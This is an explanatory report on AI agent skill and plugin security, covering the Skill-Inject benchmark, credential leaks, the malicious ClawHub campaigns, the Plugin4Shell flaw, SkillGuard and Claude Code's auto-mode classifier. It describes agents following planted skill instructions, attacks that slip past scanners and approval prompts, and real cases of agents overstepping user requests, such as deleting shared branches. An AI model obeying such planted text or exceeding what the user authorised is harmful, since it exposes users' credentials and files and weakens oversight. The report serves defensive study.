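A skill is also a stranger's text, but the user installed it so that the agent would obey it. As Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT*, finding an instruction in a skill tells a defender nothing, because the whole file consists of instructions. The model has to work out which of them are harmful. (Designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan from the user's request alone, fit skills badly because a skill is supposed to change the plan.)

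The wording of an instruction often does not show whether it is harmful, either. In one of the researchers' examples, a skill for making presentations tells the agent to back up every edited file to a central server. This is a sensible precaution if the user's company runs the server, but otherwise it sends the user's documents to a stranger.

### The Skill-Inject test

Schmotz and colleagues built a benchmark, Skill-Inject, from 23 skills for work such as document editing, payments and healthcare. They wrote 30 obvious instructions that an agent should never follow, such as deleting all the user's files, and 41 that are harmful only in some contexts, such as the backup line. They inserted these into the skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, which gave 202 pairs, 76 with obvious instructions and 126 with context-dependent ones.

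They ran the context-dependent pairs under three conditions. In the first, the agent received no guidance. In the second, a permitting policy in the system message authorised the action, so following the instruction was correct. In the third, a warning policy said the action broke the organisation's rules. An agent that refused everything would therefore fail under the permitting policy.

With no policy, the share of context-dependent instructions that agents followed ranged from 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash). Three of OpenAI's Codex models exceeded 65%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 80%" describes this condition, in which an agent cannot know whether the backup server belongs to the company. The warning policy is a fairer test of security. On average across three models, it reduced the rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, so the agents still carried out about a quarter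 of the prohibited actions. Under the permitting policy, the average was 43.1%, slightly lower than with no policy, so the models were poor at using permission as well as prohibition.

It is harder to excuse an agent for following the obvious instructions. For the right-hand column, the researchers tried each instruction at five places in the skill file and counted it as a success if it worked at least once.

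| Model | Obvious instructions followed in a single run | Followed in at least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns come from different sets of instructions, so small differences between them mean little. The large gaps between models from the same company are more informative. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, resisted best, so size alone did not make a model safer.

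How skills load also affected the results. Moving a context-dependent instruction from SKILL.md into a script raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8%, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. Adding a sentence to the skill's description, which enters the context before the user's task, raised the average success rate under the warning policy from 26.1% to 43.7%.

These figures describe models available in early 2026. Later that year, in *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran 50 of the skills with one newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, which followed 24% of the context-dependent instructions and 48% of the obvious ones. Haiku 4.5 followed only 4% of the context-dependent instructions in the rerun, compared with 41% in the original test. The choice of skills and the version of the agent's software evidently affect the results a great deal. The researchers also report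 that Claude Code sometimes failed to finish the attack for the same reason it failed to finish ordinary tasks.

Neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026. Anthropic's recent models did very well against planted text in web pages, but that result may not carry over to skills, which the user has chosen to trust.

### Secrets that careless developers expose

Skills can also leak credentials without anyone intending harm. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies such leaks in a random sample of 17,022 skills, drawn from a snapshot of all 170,226 skills on SkillsMP on 12 February 2026.

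They then searched the sample for signs of credentials, such as the opening characters of well-known API keys. About half of the skills had none. For the rest, they checked whether the instructions told the agent to handle a credential, and whether the code passed one to a function that prints, saves or sends data. This left 3,156 skills.

In the third phase, the researchers ran each of these skills with Claude Code in an isolated container. They supplied fake credentials with a marker unique to each skill so they could trace any leak. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task that made it read outside text with a planted instruction. They kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in two ordinary runs or in any run with a planted instruction.

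Finally, three researchers compared what each skill did with what its documentation said it would do. They classed 907 skills as harmless because their documentation declared what they sent and the task required it, as when a weather skill sends its key to the weather service. The other 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, had a total of 1,708 issues. The researchers judged 437 of these skills careless and 83 malicious.

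In 397 of the 520 leaking skills, the leak was visible only from the instructions and the code together. A tool that searches code for secrets would have missed most of these. The true share of leaking skills may be higher than 3.1%, because the code analysis could not follow a secret that a program copied from one variable to another, and each run lasted at most two minutes.

### How debug output reaches the model

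Printing a secret was the most common mistake in the careless skills. It accounted for 1,007 of their 1,371 issues and occurred in 352 of the skills.

Programmers often have a script print a value, such as a login token, to check that it works, and it is easy to forget to delete that line before publishing. Printing a token does little harm on the developer's own screen, but an agent's software captures what a script prints and adds it to the model's context so that the model can use the result. One skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access token and refresh token this way.

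A single forgotten print statement exposes a token that was meant to be hidden from the model. Text planted in a web page that the model reads later could then lead it to send the token to an attacker. The token could also go to another company's tool along with the rest of the conversation, as a server password went to PDF Exporter in 2023.

Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from a script's output before that output reaches the model. This would protect users even from skills nobody has fixed. Removal works well for API keys with a known format but less well for ordinary passwords, which look like any other word.

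The paper describes 89.6% of the leaked credentials as immediately exploitable, but that figure is a share of skills, not credentials: 466 of the 520 exposed a credential through at least one channel while running, without needing special privileges. The other 54 had secrets only in their files. "Exploitable" is also too strong a word for many of the 466, because in 394 skills the secret appeared in program output, and an attacker would still have had to get it out of the context. Only 68 skills sent credentials directly to an attacker's server. Of the careless skills, 237 leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs but leaked when they read planted text, so fewer would probably leak with a model that resists injection better.

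### Why deleting a secret is not enough

Of the 437 careless skills, 107 had passwords, keys or tokens written into their files, where anyone who downloaded the skill could read them. In about 72% of these cases, the project's history mentioned an AI assistant such as Copilot or Claude. Chen and colleagues suspect that coding assistants spread the habit of writing credentials into files. To show this, they would need to compare these projects with skills that don't have this flaw, since developers probably wrote many of those with AI too.

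After the researchers reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases. However, GitHub users often copy repositories, and deleting a credential from the original does not remove it from these copies, called forks. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. The owner of an exposed key therefore has to revoke it at the service that issued it, which disables it in every copy.

Nobody can revoke malicious code the way they can revoke a leaked credential. Chen and colleagues traced one harmful program to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names. SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, but a marketplace can remove only its own listings.

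### How many skills are malicious

Researchers have reached very different figures for the share of malicious skills.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries, January 2026 | 157 (0.16%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 from SkillsMP, February 2026 | 83 (0.49%) |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub, early February 2026 | 341 (11.9%) |
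| Koi, update | More than 10,700 on ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | 824 (under 8%) |

Liu and colleagues used the strictest method. They first searched code and instructions for suspicious patterns, which appeared in 4,287 skills. They ran these skills in isolated containers baited with fake keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers then examined the 762 by hand and confirmed 157. The count is probably too low, because the team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

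The 157 confirmed skills averaged four harmful features each, which suggests the harm was deliberate. Some stole credentials through code they fetched from outside, and others used written instructions to manipulate the agent. Skills that did one tended not to do the other. One actor, who imitated well-known brands, had published 54.1% of the confirmed skills. The registries have removed all 157.

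The share is much higher on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. But Koi (2026), a security firm, attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills it found there to what appeared to be one campaign, which it called ClawHavoc. Attackers can easily upload hundreds of near-identical skills, so these percentages reflect their persistence more than a user's chance of installing a malicious skill.

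### What the ClawHub campaigns stole

The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube downloaders, automatic updaters and links to Gmail and Google Drive. Their documentation looked professional and told the user to install another program, which was malware, before using the skill.

On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions, and the keys developers use to log in to servers. The Windows version recorded keystrokes. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on skills, reports that the campaign eventually grew to nearly 1,200 skills.

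False requirements were the usual method of attack on ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (2026) studied 703 malicious skills from the marketplace's public repositories and found this method in 607 of them. Most of these attacks needed no clever injection, because a person who followed the instructions by hand would have installed the malware even if their model resisted every planted instruction.

A few skills targeted the agent's own credentials. One that Koi found posed as a weather tool, read the OpenClaw settings file where users keep their keys, and sent its contents to an outside address. Two others contained working code for searching a betting market, with a hidden line that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill, from a different collection, that routed financial queries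 and any session tokens they contained through the attacker's server.

An attacker can misuse a user's accounts without stealing credentials. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a malicious skill can act through the sessions in which the agent is already logged in. The requests come from the user's own computer, so the service that receives them has little reason to suspect an attacker.

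### How the marketplaces responded

Secure Blink reports that Koi gave ClawHub its list of malicious skills for removal, and that OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills. Users may not notice a problem to report until after the malware has run. When the security company Trend Micro examined a related group of skills, ClawHub had removed the listings, but the code was still in its GitHub repository and on other skill sites, including SkillsMP.

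ClawHub later added automatic scans, including a check by the malware service VirusTotal, but Yuan and colleagues report that the marketplace accepts publishers whose accounts are only a week old.

People often ask an agent which skill to install, and the agent may recommend one that does not exist. Yuan and colleagues put 15,000 requests to 12 combinations of models and agent software, then checked the recommended names against the registries and GitHub. Between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names did not exist. Many of the invented names recurred, so an attacker could publish a malicious skill under one of them and wait for an agent to recommend it.

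Making the agent look up real skills reduced the rate of invented skill names from 40.8% to 3.2% on average. Even then, the best-defended agent found the right skill only about one time in six. The researchers want registries to reserve commonly invented names, which would protect users whatever agent they use.

### Scanning before publication

A scan that only reads a skill's files produces too many false alarms to be useful by itself. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, at most 1.1% of the skills that such methods flagged were malicious. Adding the test runs and the review raised this to 99.6%. But this is slow, and a skill that waits until the test is over to do anything malicious will appear harmless.

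Schmotz and colleagues asked several language models to screen the Skill-Inject files. The models approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills and caught most of the altered ones. Most of the models also rejected skills with added instructions that the organisation's policy permitted, so a company that relied on them would lose some legitimate skills.

Attackers have learned to pass scans. In the ClawHavoc campaign, the malware was usually outside the skill, and on Windows it was in a password-protected archive that antivirus software could not open. The TrojanPony campaign, running since July 2026, offers "improved" copies of popular coding skills. The copies include a genuine, validly signed program that loads the attacker's code from the same folder. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes the result for Windows users.

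ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that in late November the security firm AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories, 413 of them forks. The attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add it to 20 repositories belonging to real developers. The original account was gone by then, but the marketplace skills.sh still listed one of the malicious skills, with passing marks from three security audits.

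A scan also doesn't cover later versions of a skill. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. Replaced plugins pose the same danger.

### SkillGuard's permissions for each skill

Pan and colleagues propose SkillGuard, a system that limits what a skill can do while it runs. Each skill has a manifest that lists the permissions it needs, much as a phone app does. Before each tool call, SkillGuard determines which permission the call requires and checks it against the manifest. It can then allow the call, block it or prompt the user, who may approve it once or for the session.

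A single command can do many things, so SkillGuard first has another model read the command and any scripts it would run. For example, a skill that edits Word documents needs to read and write files. If someone adds a "backup" script that uploads each document, the other model should notice that the script sends data to the web. The skill's manifest does not include permission to do that, so SkillGuard blocks the script, however reasonable the instruction sounds.

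The researchers tested this on 50 skills from Skill-Inject and approved every request that a manifest covered, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks.

| Agent and model | Context-dependent attacks, without and with SkillGuard | Obvious attacks, without and with | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
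| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |

SkillGuard cut successful attacks by about half overall, but the 54% success rate on Gemini is still far too high for an agent with access to real credentials. Codex was better protected but completed fewer legitimate tasks as a result, often because a manifest lacked a permission the work needed. The agents also used about 25% more text on average, which raises the cost of running them.

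Many of the remaining attacks used the skill's legitimate permissions. One skill was allowed to send email, and the planted instruction was to forward the whole inbox. SkillGuard could not distinguish this from mail the user wanted to send. Pan and colleagues suggest listing the permitted web addresses as well as the permitted actions. That would stop uploads to unknown servers, but a mail skill must be able to email new recipients.

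The test also assumed honest manifests. Two of the researchers based them on the skills before any attacks were added. The publisher of a malicious skill would write its manifest and could request access to files and the web from the start. The manifest could still help marketplace reviewers, who might question why a weather skill needs to read stored keys. Users are a weaker check because they would constantly have to approve risky requests from ordinary skills. In a survey of real skills, Pan and colleagues found that about three-quarters of permissions belonged to the two classes they rated riskiest. No manifest would have helped a ClawHavoc victim who installed the extra program by hand, because SkillGuard monitors only what the agent does.

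### Harmless skills that do harm together

Scans and manifests cover each skill separately. In October 2026, Zhou, Yang and colleagues reported in *Runaway Reaction* that two skills that are harmless individually can cause harm when an agent uses both. For example, one skill may load a project's settings, including its keys, while another sends data to a web address. Each does what its description says, but together they can send the keys to an outsider.

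The researchers chose pairs of public skills whose functions could combine in this way and gave an agent only harmless requests. With the skills unchanged, 17.0% of these pairs produced the harmful result, compared with 3.1% of pairs picked at random. Three commercial scanners had passed about 98% of the chosen skills. An ordinary user's risk is closer to 3.1%, because the researchers selected the other pairs to be dangerous. But many users install dozens of skills, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of skills.

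SkillGuard would probably miss some of these cases. It checks each action against the permissions of the whole session, so if one loaded skill is allowed to read keys and another is allowed to send data, the agent can do both. The GitHub connector had the same weakness, since reading private code and publishing to a public repository were each legitimate. Willison's three-part test is therefore more useful when users apply it to all the skills in a session at once. Users can also keep skills that handle secrets out of sessions that load skills for sending data, though some jobs will then take two steps.

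## Plugin4Shell: when a reviewed plugin is replaced

A marketplace's review covers only the version of a plugin that was examined, and the plugin's author can change the code afterwards. Marketplaces for coding agents can guard against this by pinning, which means recording the exact version they approved and telling the agent to install that one. On 17 September 2026 the security firm AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a security flaw in how four widely used coding agents handled pinned plugins: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

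### What pinning is meant to guarantee

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue in which each entry gives the address of a plugin's code, often in a repository that the author controls. Most authors manage their code with Git, a program that keeps every saved version of a project and gives each one a 40-character identifier computed from its contents. Changing even one file produces a different identifier, so the identifier works as a fingerprint for that version.

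After a review, the marketplace can pin the plugin by putting the fingerprint of the approved version in its catalogue. The agent should then install that version, whatever the author adds to the repository later. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation for Copilot described pinned plugins as immune to such changes.

Even when pinning works, it preserves whatever the reviewers approved, including anything harmful they missed. It also covers only the plugin's own files. In an August 2026 guide for plugin authors, the software company Red Hat points out that a plugin can connect the agent to an MCP server, whose operator can alter what the server returns, including its tool descriptions, without changing the plugin.

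An unchanged plugin can also be easy to misuse. Red Hat gives the example of Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace that read rule files from the user's project and passed them to the model as trusted instructions. The firm Pluto Security planted five such files in a test with Claude Opus 4.6, and all five led the model to leak secrets from the computer. Anthropic closed the report because the user had already agreed to trust the project's folder.

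Pinning is optional, and many plugins may have no pin. A user who installs an unpinned plugin gets whatever the repository contains that day. Red Hat wrote that Claude Code's marketplace offered no version pinning, but AIR's account contradicts this.

### The missing check

The agents did not check that the code they received was the approved version. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make an agent install different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

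This flaw was in the ordinary software that installs plugins, so neither careful reviewers nor a model that ignored every planted instruction would have prevented the attack. But the attacker had to be the plugin's author, steal a maintainer's account, or take over the repository in some other way. A stranger could not exploit the flaw with an email or a GitHub issue.

The "millions" of affected agents in the headline of AIR's *Plugin4Shell* is a reasonable description of how many people used the four products, but probably far fewer had a plugin that an attacker could replace. If a plugin's repository was on GitHub, GitHub's own rules blocked the attack on three of the agents, but not on Gemini CLI. As Sakis explains in *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the danger for those three came from plugins on other services, such as Bitbucket, or on a company's own server. The agents officially supported these,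 and companies that keep their code private may prefer them.

### How automatic updates removed the user's decision

Users choose which plugins to install, but Claude Code and Codex then update them automatically by default. In the attack AIR describes, an author submits a harmless plugin, which passes review, and the marketplace later approves a harmless update. The author then substitutes malicious code, and users' agents install it at the next automatic update without the users doing anything, perhaps months after they chose the plugin.

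With manual updates, users could have waited or refused, but they would have had no reason to, because the agent would still have reported the approved version. Sakis recommends turning off automatic plugin updates where an agent has no fix, and notes that an update the user starts is still vulnerable. Turning off automatic updates also delays fixes to the plugins themselves.

The agents also update themselves, which probably did more good than harm, because most users of Claude Code and Codex would have received the fix well before AIR published the flaw. Users who had frozen an old version, as some companies do for stability, would have had to install the fix themselves.

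### What a replaced plugin can reach

A coding agent's plugin runs with the rights of the agent's user, usually a software developer. According to Red Hat, Claude Code plugins do not run in a sandbox, so their scripts can reach the same files and keys as a skill's scripts. AIR adds that an employee's agent often has the employee's own access to internal company systems, including those that serve customers. An attacker who replaces the plugin gets all of this access without needing a second flaw.

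Plugins can also include hooks, which are commands that run automatically without the model deciding to use them, for example at the start of every session, before the user has typed anything. Red Hat cites a demonstration by PromptArmor in which a malicious hook got past Claude Code's approval prompt. The user approves the plugin as a whole and may never see a list of the hooks, scripts and servers it includes.

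Removing a malicious plugin may not be enough. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a family of malware that adds commands to Claude Code's settings. These commands can keep running after the user uninstalls the package that added them. Anyone who finds that a plugin has been replaced should therefore check the agent's settings and revoke any credentials the plugin could read, as after the theft from Drift.

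### The vendors' responses

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working demonstrations, and reported it to all four vendors in June. Anthropic released a fixed version on 16 June and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day. Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not fix Gemini CLI. AIR verified OpenAI's fix on 12 August and published its findings five weeks later.

| Agent | First fixed version | Vendor's position |
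|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Fixed in June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Fixed by 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No response to AIR between its June report and publication |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users and directs them to Antigravity |

Digital Matters searched the vendors' pages on 27 September and found no fix for the flaw in Copilot's change log. Trent's account of 26 October mentions no later fix from Microsoft and no change in Google's position. Google had moved consumer users to Antigravity in June, so few people may still depend on Gemini CLI. Those who do should replace it, as Sakis advises, especially on a computer that holds cloud keys. Copilot users have no such clear alternative, but they can use only plugins hosted on GitHub.

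Anthropic fixed the flaw quickly but told users little. Its release notes for version 2.1.179 have nine entries, on matters such as scrolling and lost connections, and none mentions the missing check. OpenAI's change log has a short line about verifying plugin versions. Once AIR had published the details, there was much less reason to keep quiet to protect users of other vendors' products that were still vulnerable. Digital Matters, citing The Hacker News, reports that by 18 September none of the four vendors had issued a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE number. Many companies use CVE numbers to identify programs that need urgent updates, so a company that had frozen its version of Claude Code could easily have missed this update.

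### What AIR demonstrated and what attackers have done

AIR showed that the attack worked on all four agents. Trent's October survey of attacks on coding agents covers several real incidents, but none that used Plugin4Shell. This is only modestly reassuring, because a victim's agent would have reported a normal installation.

AIR had run a related test on real users in June. It created a skill for building landing pages, had it added to a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, and that about 26,000 agents used it, some on corporate accounts. Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) describes how the skill told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address, and how AIR changed those instructions after the review. Checking the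 skill's fingerprint would not have revealed the change, because the skill itself was still the same.

AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents. The skill collected only email addresses, though a real attacker could have collected much more. Hoppe found the skill file, the marketplace's review and the proposal to add the skill on GitHub, so there is independent evidence of how it entered the marketplace. The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR alone.

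AIR also counted 925 skills whose original repositories had changed hands without their maintainers' consent, and it put the number of affected agents at 134,000. Its summary does not say clearly who took over the repositories. Sakis attributes the takeovers to AIR's own research. If so, the figures show how many agents an attacker could have reached, not how many were victims. They also cover skills in general, and AIR does not say how many were pinned. Still, they suggest that it is not hard to gain control of a repository people already trust, which is the main requirement for Plugin4Shell.

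Criminals have used simpler methods to replace harmless code, such as altering copied skills after publication. In August 2026, TechRadar reported, based on research by the firm Zenity, that one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although one person or program can account for many downloads. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that GitHub and the web company Vercel removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure, but anyone who had already installed one had to delete it by hand.

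Attackers have also taken over genuine repositories, as the TrojanPony campaign did with a stolen GitHub token. Trent describes another case, which the security firm Mandiant reported in September. An attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a malicious package. After someone installed the package, the attacker stole GitHub tokens and spread a worm through about 100 of the company's repositories. The attackers didn't need Plugin4Shell in either case, but with this access they could have used it against any of those repositories that held a pinned plugin on a vulnerable host.

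### Which defences would have caught it

The direct remedy is for the agent to check the fingerprint after download and stop if the version it received differs from the one in the catalogue. This would have caught every replacement that relied on Plugin4Shell, and Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes it as a one-line fix. It requires no action from the user and should not interfere with legitimate plugins. The agent has to make the comparison because the marketplace has no access to what arrives on the user's computer. If the agent repeats the check whenever it loads a plugin, it can also detect files altered since installation.

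Signed releases offer less certain protection. A digital signature lets software verify who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Red Hat recommends Sigstore, which ties each signature to the publisher's identity and records it in a public log, and SLSA, a framework for documenting how a release was built. If the agents had required the author's signature, an attacker who could change the repository but not sign a release would have failed. But a dishonest author, or an attacker who controlled the release process, could still have signed the malicious version. The marketplace could prevent this by signing the version it approved, but only if the agent checked that signature against the files it received. The agents had skipped the same kind of check with the fingerprint.

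Red Hat also wants someone other than the author to review every change to a plugin, so that one stolen account is not enough to publish malicious code. These reviews take time, and they do not stop owners who decide to attack their users.

Another defence is to ask the user again when a plugin requests new rights. This would not have caught Plugin4Shell because these plugins already have the user's full rights, so a malicious replacement would not need to request more. The defence would be more useful if each plugin started with a short list of permissions, as in SkillGuard. A weather plugin that later needed to read stored keys would then have to request permission, and the agent could block it if the user refused.

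Some tools also ask the user about code changes. Hashgraph Online's *AI Plugin Scanner* describes HOL Guard, which reviews new or changed plugins before they run and can allow them, block them or ask the user. A tool like this could have caught the replacement if it compared the files themselves rather than relying on the version the agent reported. But legitimate updates change the code too, and a user who has already approved twenty of them has little reason to refuse the next. Automatically comparing the code with the approved version is much better than asking the user, who usually cannot judge the change. Requests for new rights are easier to understand and should be less frequent.

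A company's list of approved plugin names would not have helped, since the replaced plugin would have been on it. A company that installed plugins only from its own copy of the reviewed code would have been safe, because the author could not have changed that copy. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* advertises a product that lets a company run its own marketplace this way. The product records which computers and build systems downloaded each version, so the company can find them if a version later proves malicious. Someone still has to review each update before it goes into the marketplace, which is a lot of work for a small firm, and employees have to wait for new versions.

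## Claude Code: from approval prompts to an automatic check

Prompts about an agent's individual actions can become as routine as prompts about plugin updates. Claude Code originally relied on such prompts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that by default it could only read files and needed the user's explicit approval to edit one or run a command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model checks most of the riskier actions and decides whether each may run. In August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

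### Modes, rules and the sandbox

A permission mode determines what Claude Code may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files in the project, and common file commands such as copy, move and delete |
| Plan | Reading and exploratory commands; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
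| Auto | Most actions, after an automatic check of the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Reading and tools the user approved in advance; the software refuses everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no check |

Users can add their own rules. An allow rule lets a certain kind of command, such as a project's test command, run without a prompt. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, including the one that bypasses permissions.

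Claude Code also has a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a running command can reach. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that a task needing access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

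*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such settings on six coding agents, including Claude Code, all running the model GLM-5.2. Letting the agents skip confirmations raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%. Cutting off the network lowered the rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but task completion fell by 24.5 percentage points. Newer Claude models would probably resist more of these attacks, so the 95.6% is not an estimate for a typical Claude Code user. The trials also appear to have been automated. If so, the 29.2% is the success rate when nobody approves a prompt, whereas real users approve most of them.

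### How people used the prompts

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March Anthropic had put the figure at 93%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people must approve many actions.

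The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are inattentive, because an attentive user would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all were safe. The comparison with plans shows that users will refuse Claude's proposals when they have a reason to. It does not settle the question, though, because users reject plans to have Claude revise them, often for reasons unrelated to safety.

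Users' settings show more clearly how much they wanted to avoid prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Some of these rules are broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete or upload files. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, though it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules.

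A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. Auto mode would give those sessions a check where they had none. It has to meet a higher standard for people who had been reading each prompt carefully, because it would replace their own review.

### What auto mode checks

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that only read or search run immediately, as do actions covered by a narrow allow rule. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as those that permit any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

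Edits to files inside the project also run without a check. Anthropic explains that developers can review and undo these edits with version control software such as Git. The documentation lists some protected files as exceptions, including Claude Code's own settings.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. In auto mode, it could have listed the branches, but the classifier should have blocked the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

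The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a single yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is needed only occasionally.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Without the explanations, the agent's claims that a deletion is safe or that the user has already agreed to it cannot influence the classifier. Leaving out the results keeps text planted in them away from the classifier. If a web page leads the agent to upload a file of passwords, the classifier receives the upload call but no request for it from the user, whatever text the page contains.

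This also withholds useful information. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the number in a search or invented it. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

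The agent still reads web pages and files, so a separate scan checks tool results for planted instructions before the agent receives them. The scan leaves suspicious text in place but adds a warning to be wary of it and keep to the user's request. An attacker therefore has to mislead the agent despite any warning, and also get the resulting action past a classifier that was never given the planted text.

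When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to publish any changes. The classifier should then block actions that break those limits, but in a long session Claude Code may lose the instruction when it summarises earlier messages to save space. A deny rule is not lost this way.

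### Anthropic's results from March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees. The second contained 52 real cases in which Claude tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
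|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most of the mistaken blocks, but it roughly triples the share of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic had a practical reason to accept this, because if auto mode blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, an agent would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 of them, and the prompts would return.

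The 17% figure is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set therefore excludes overreaching that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to spot.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. The company acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed each action.

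### The study of 1,053 testers

To find out how carefully people review prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

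| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed.

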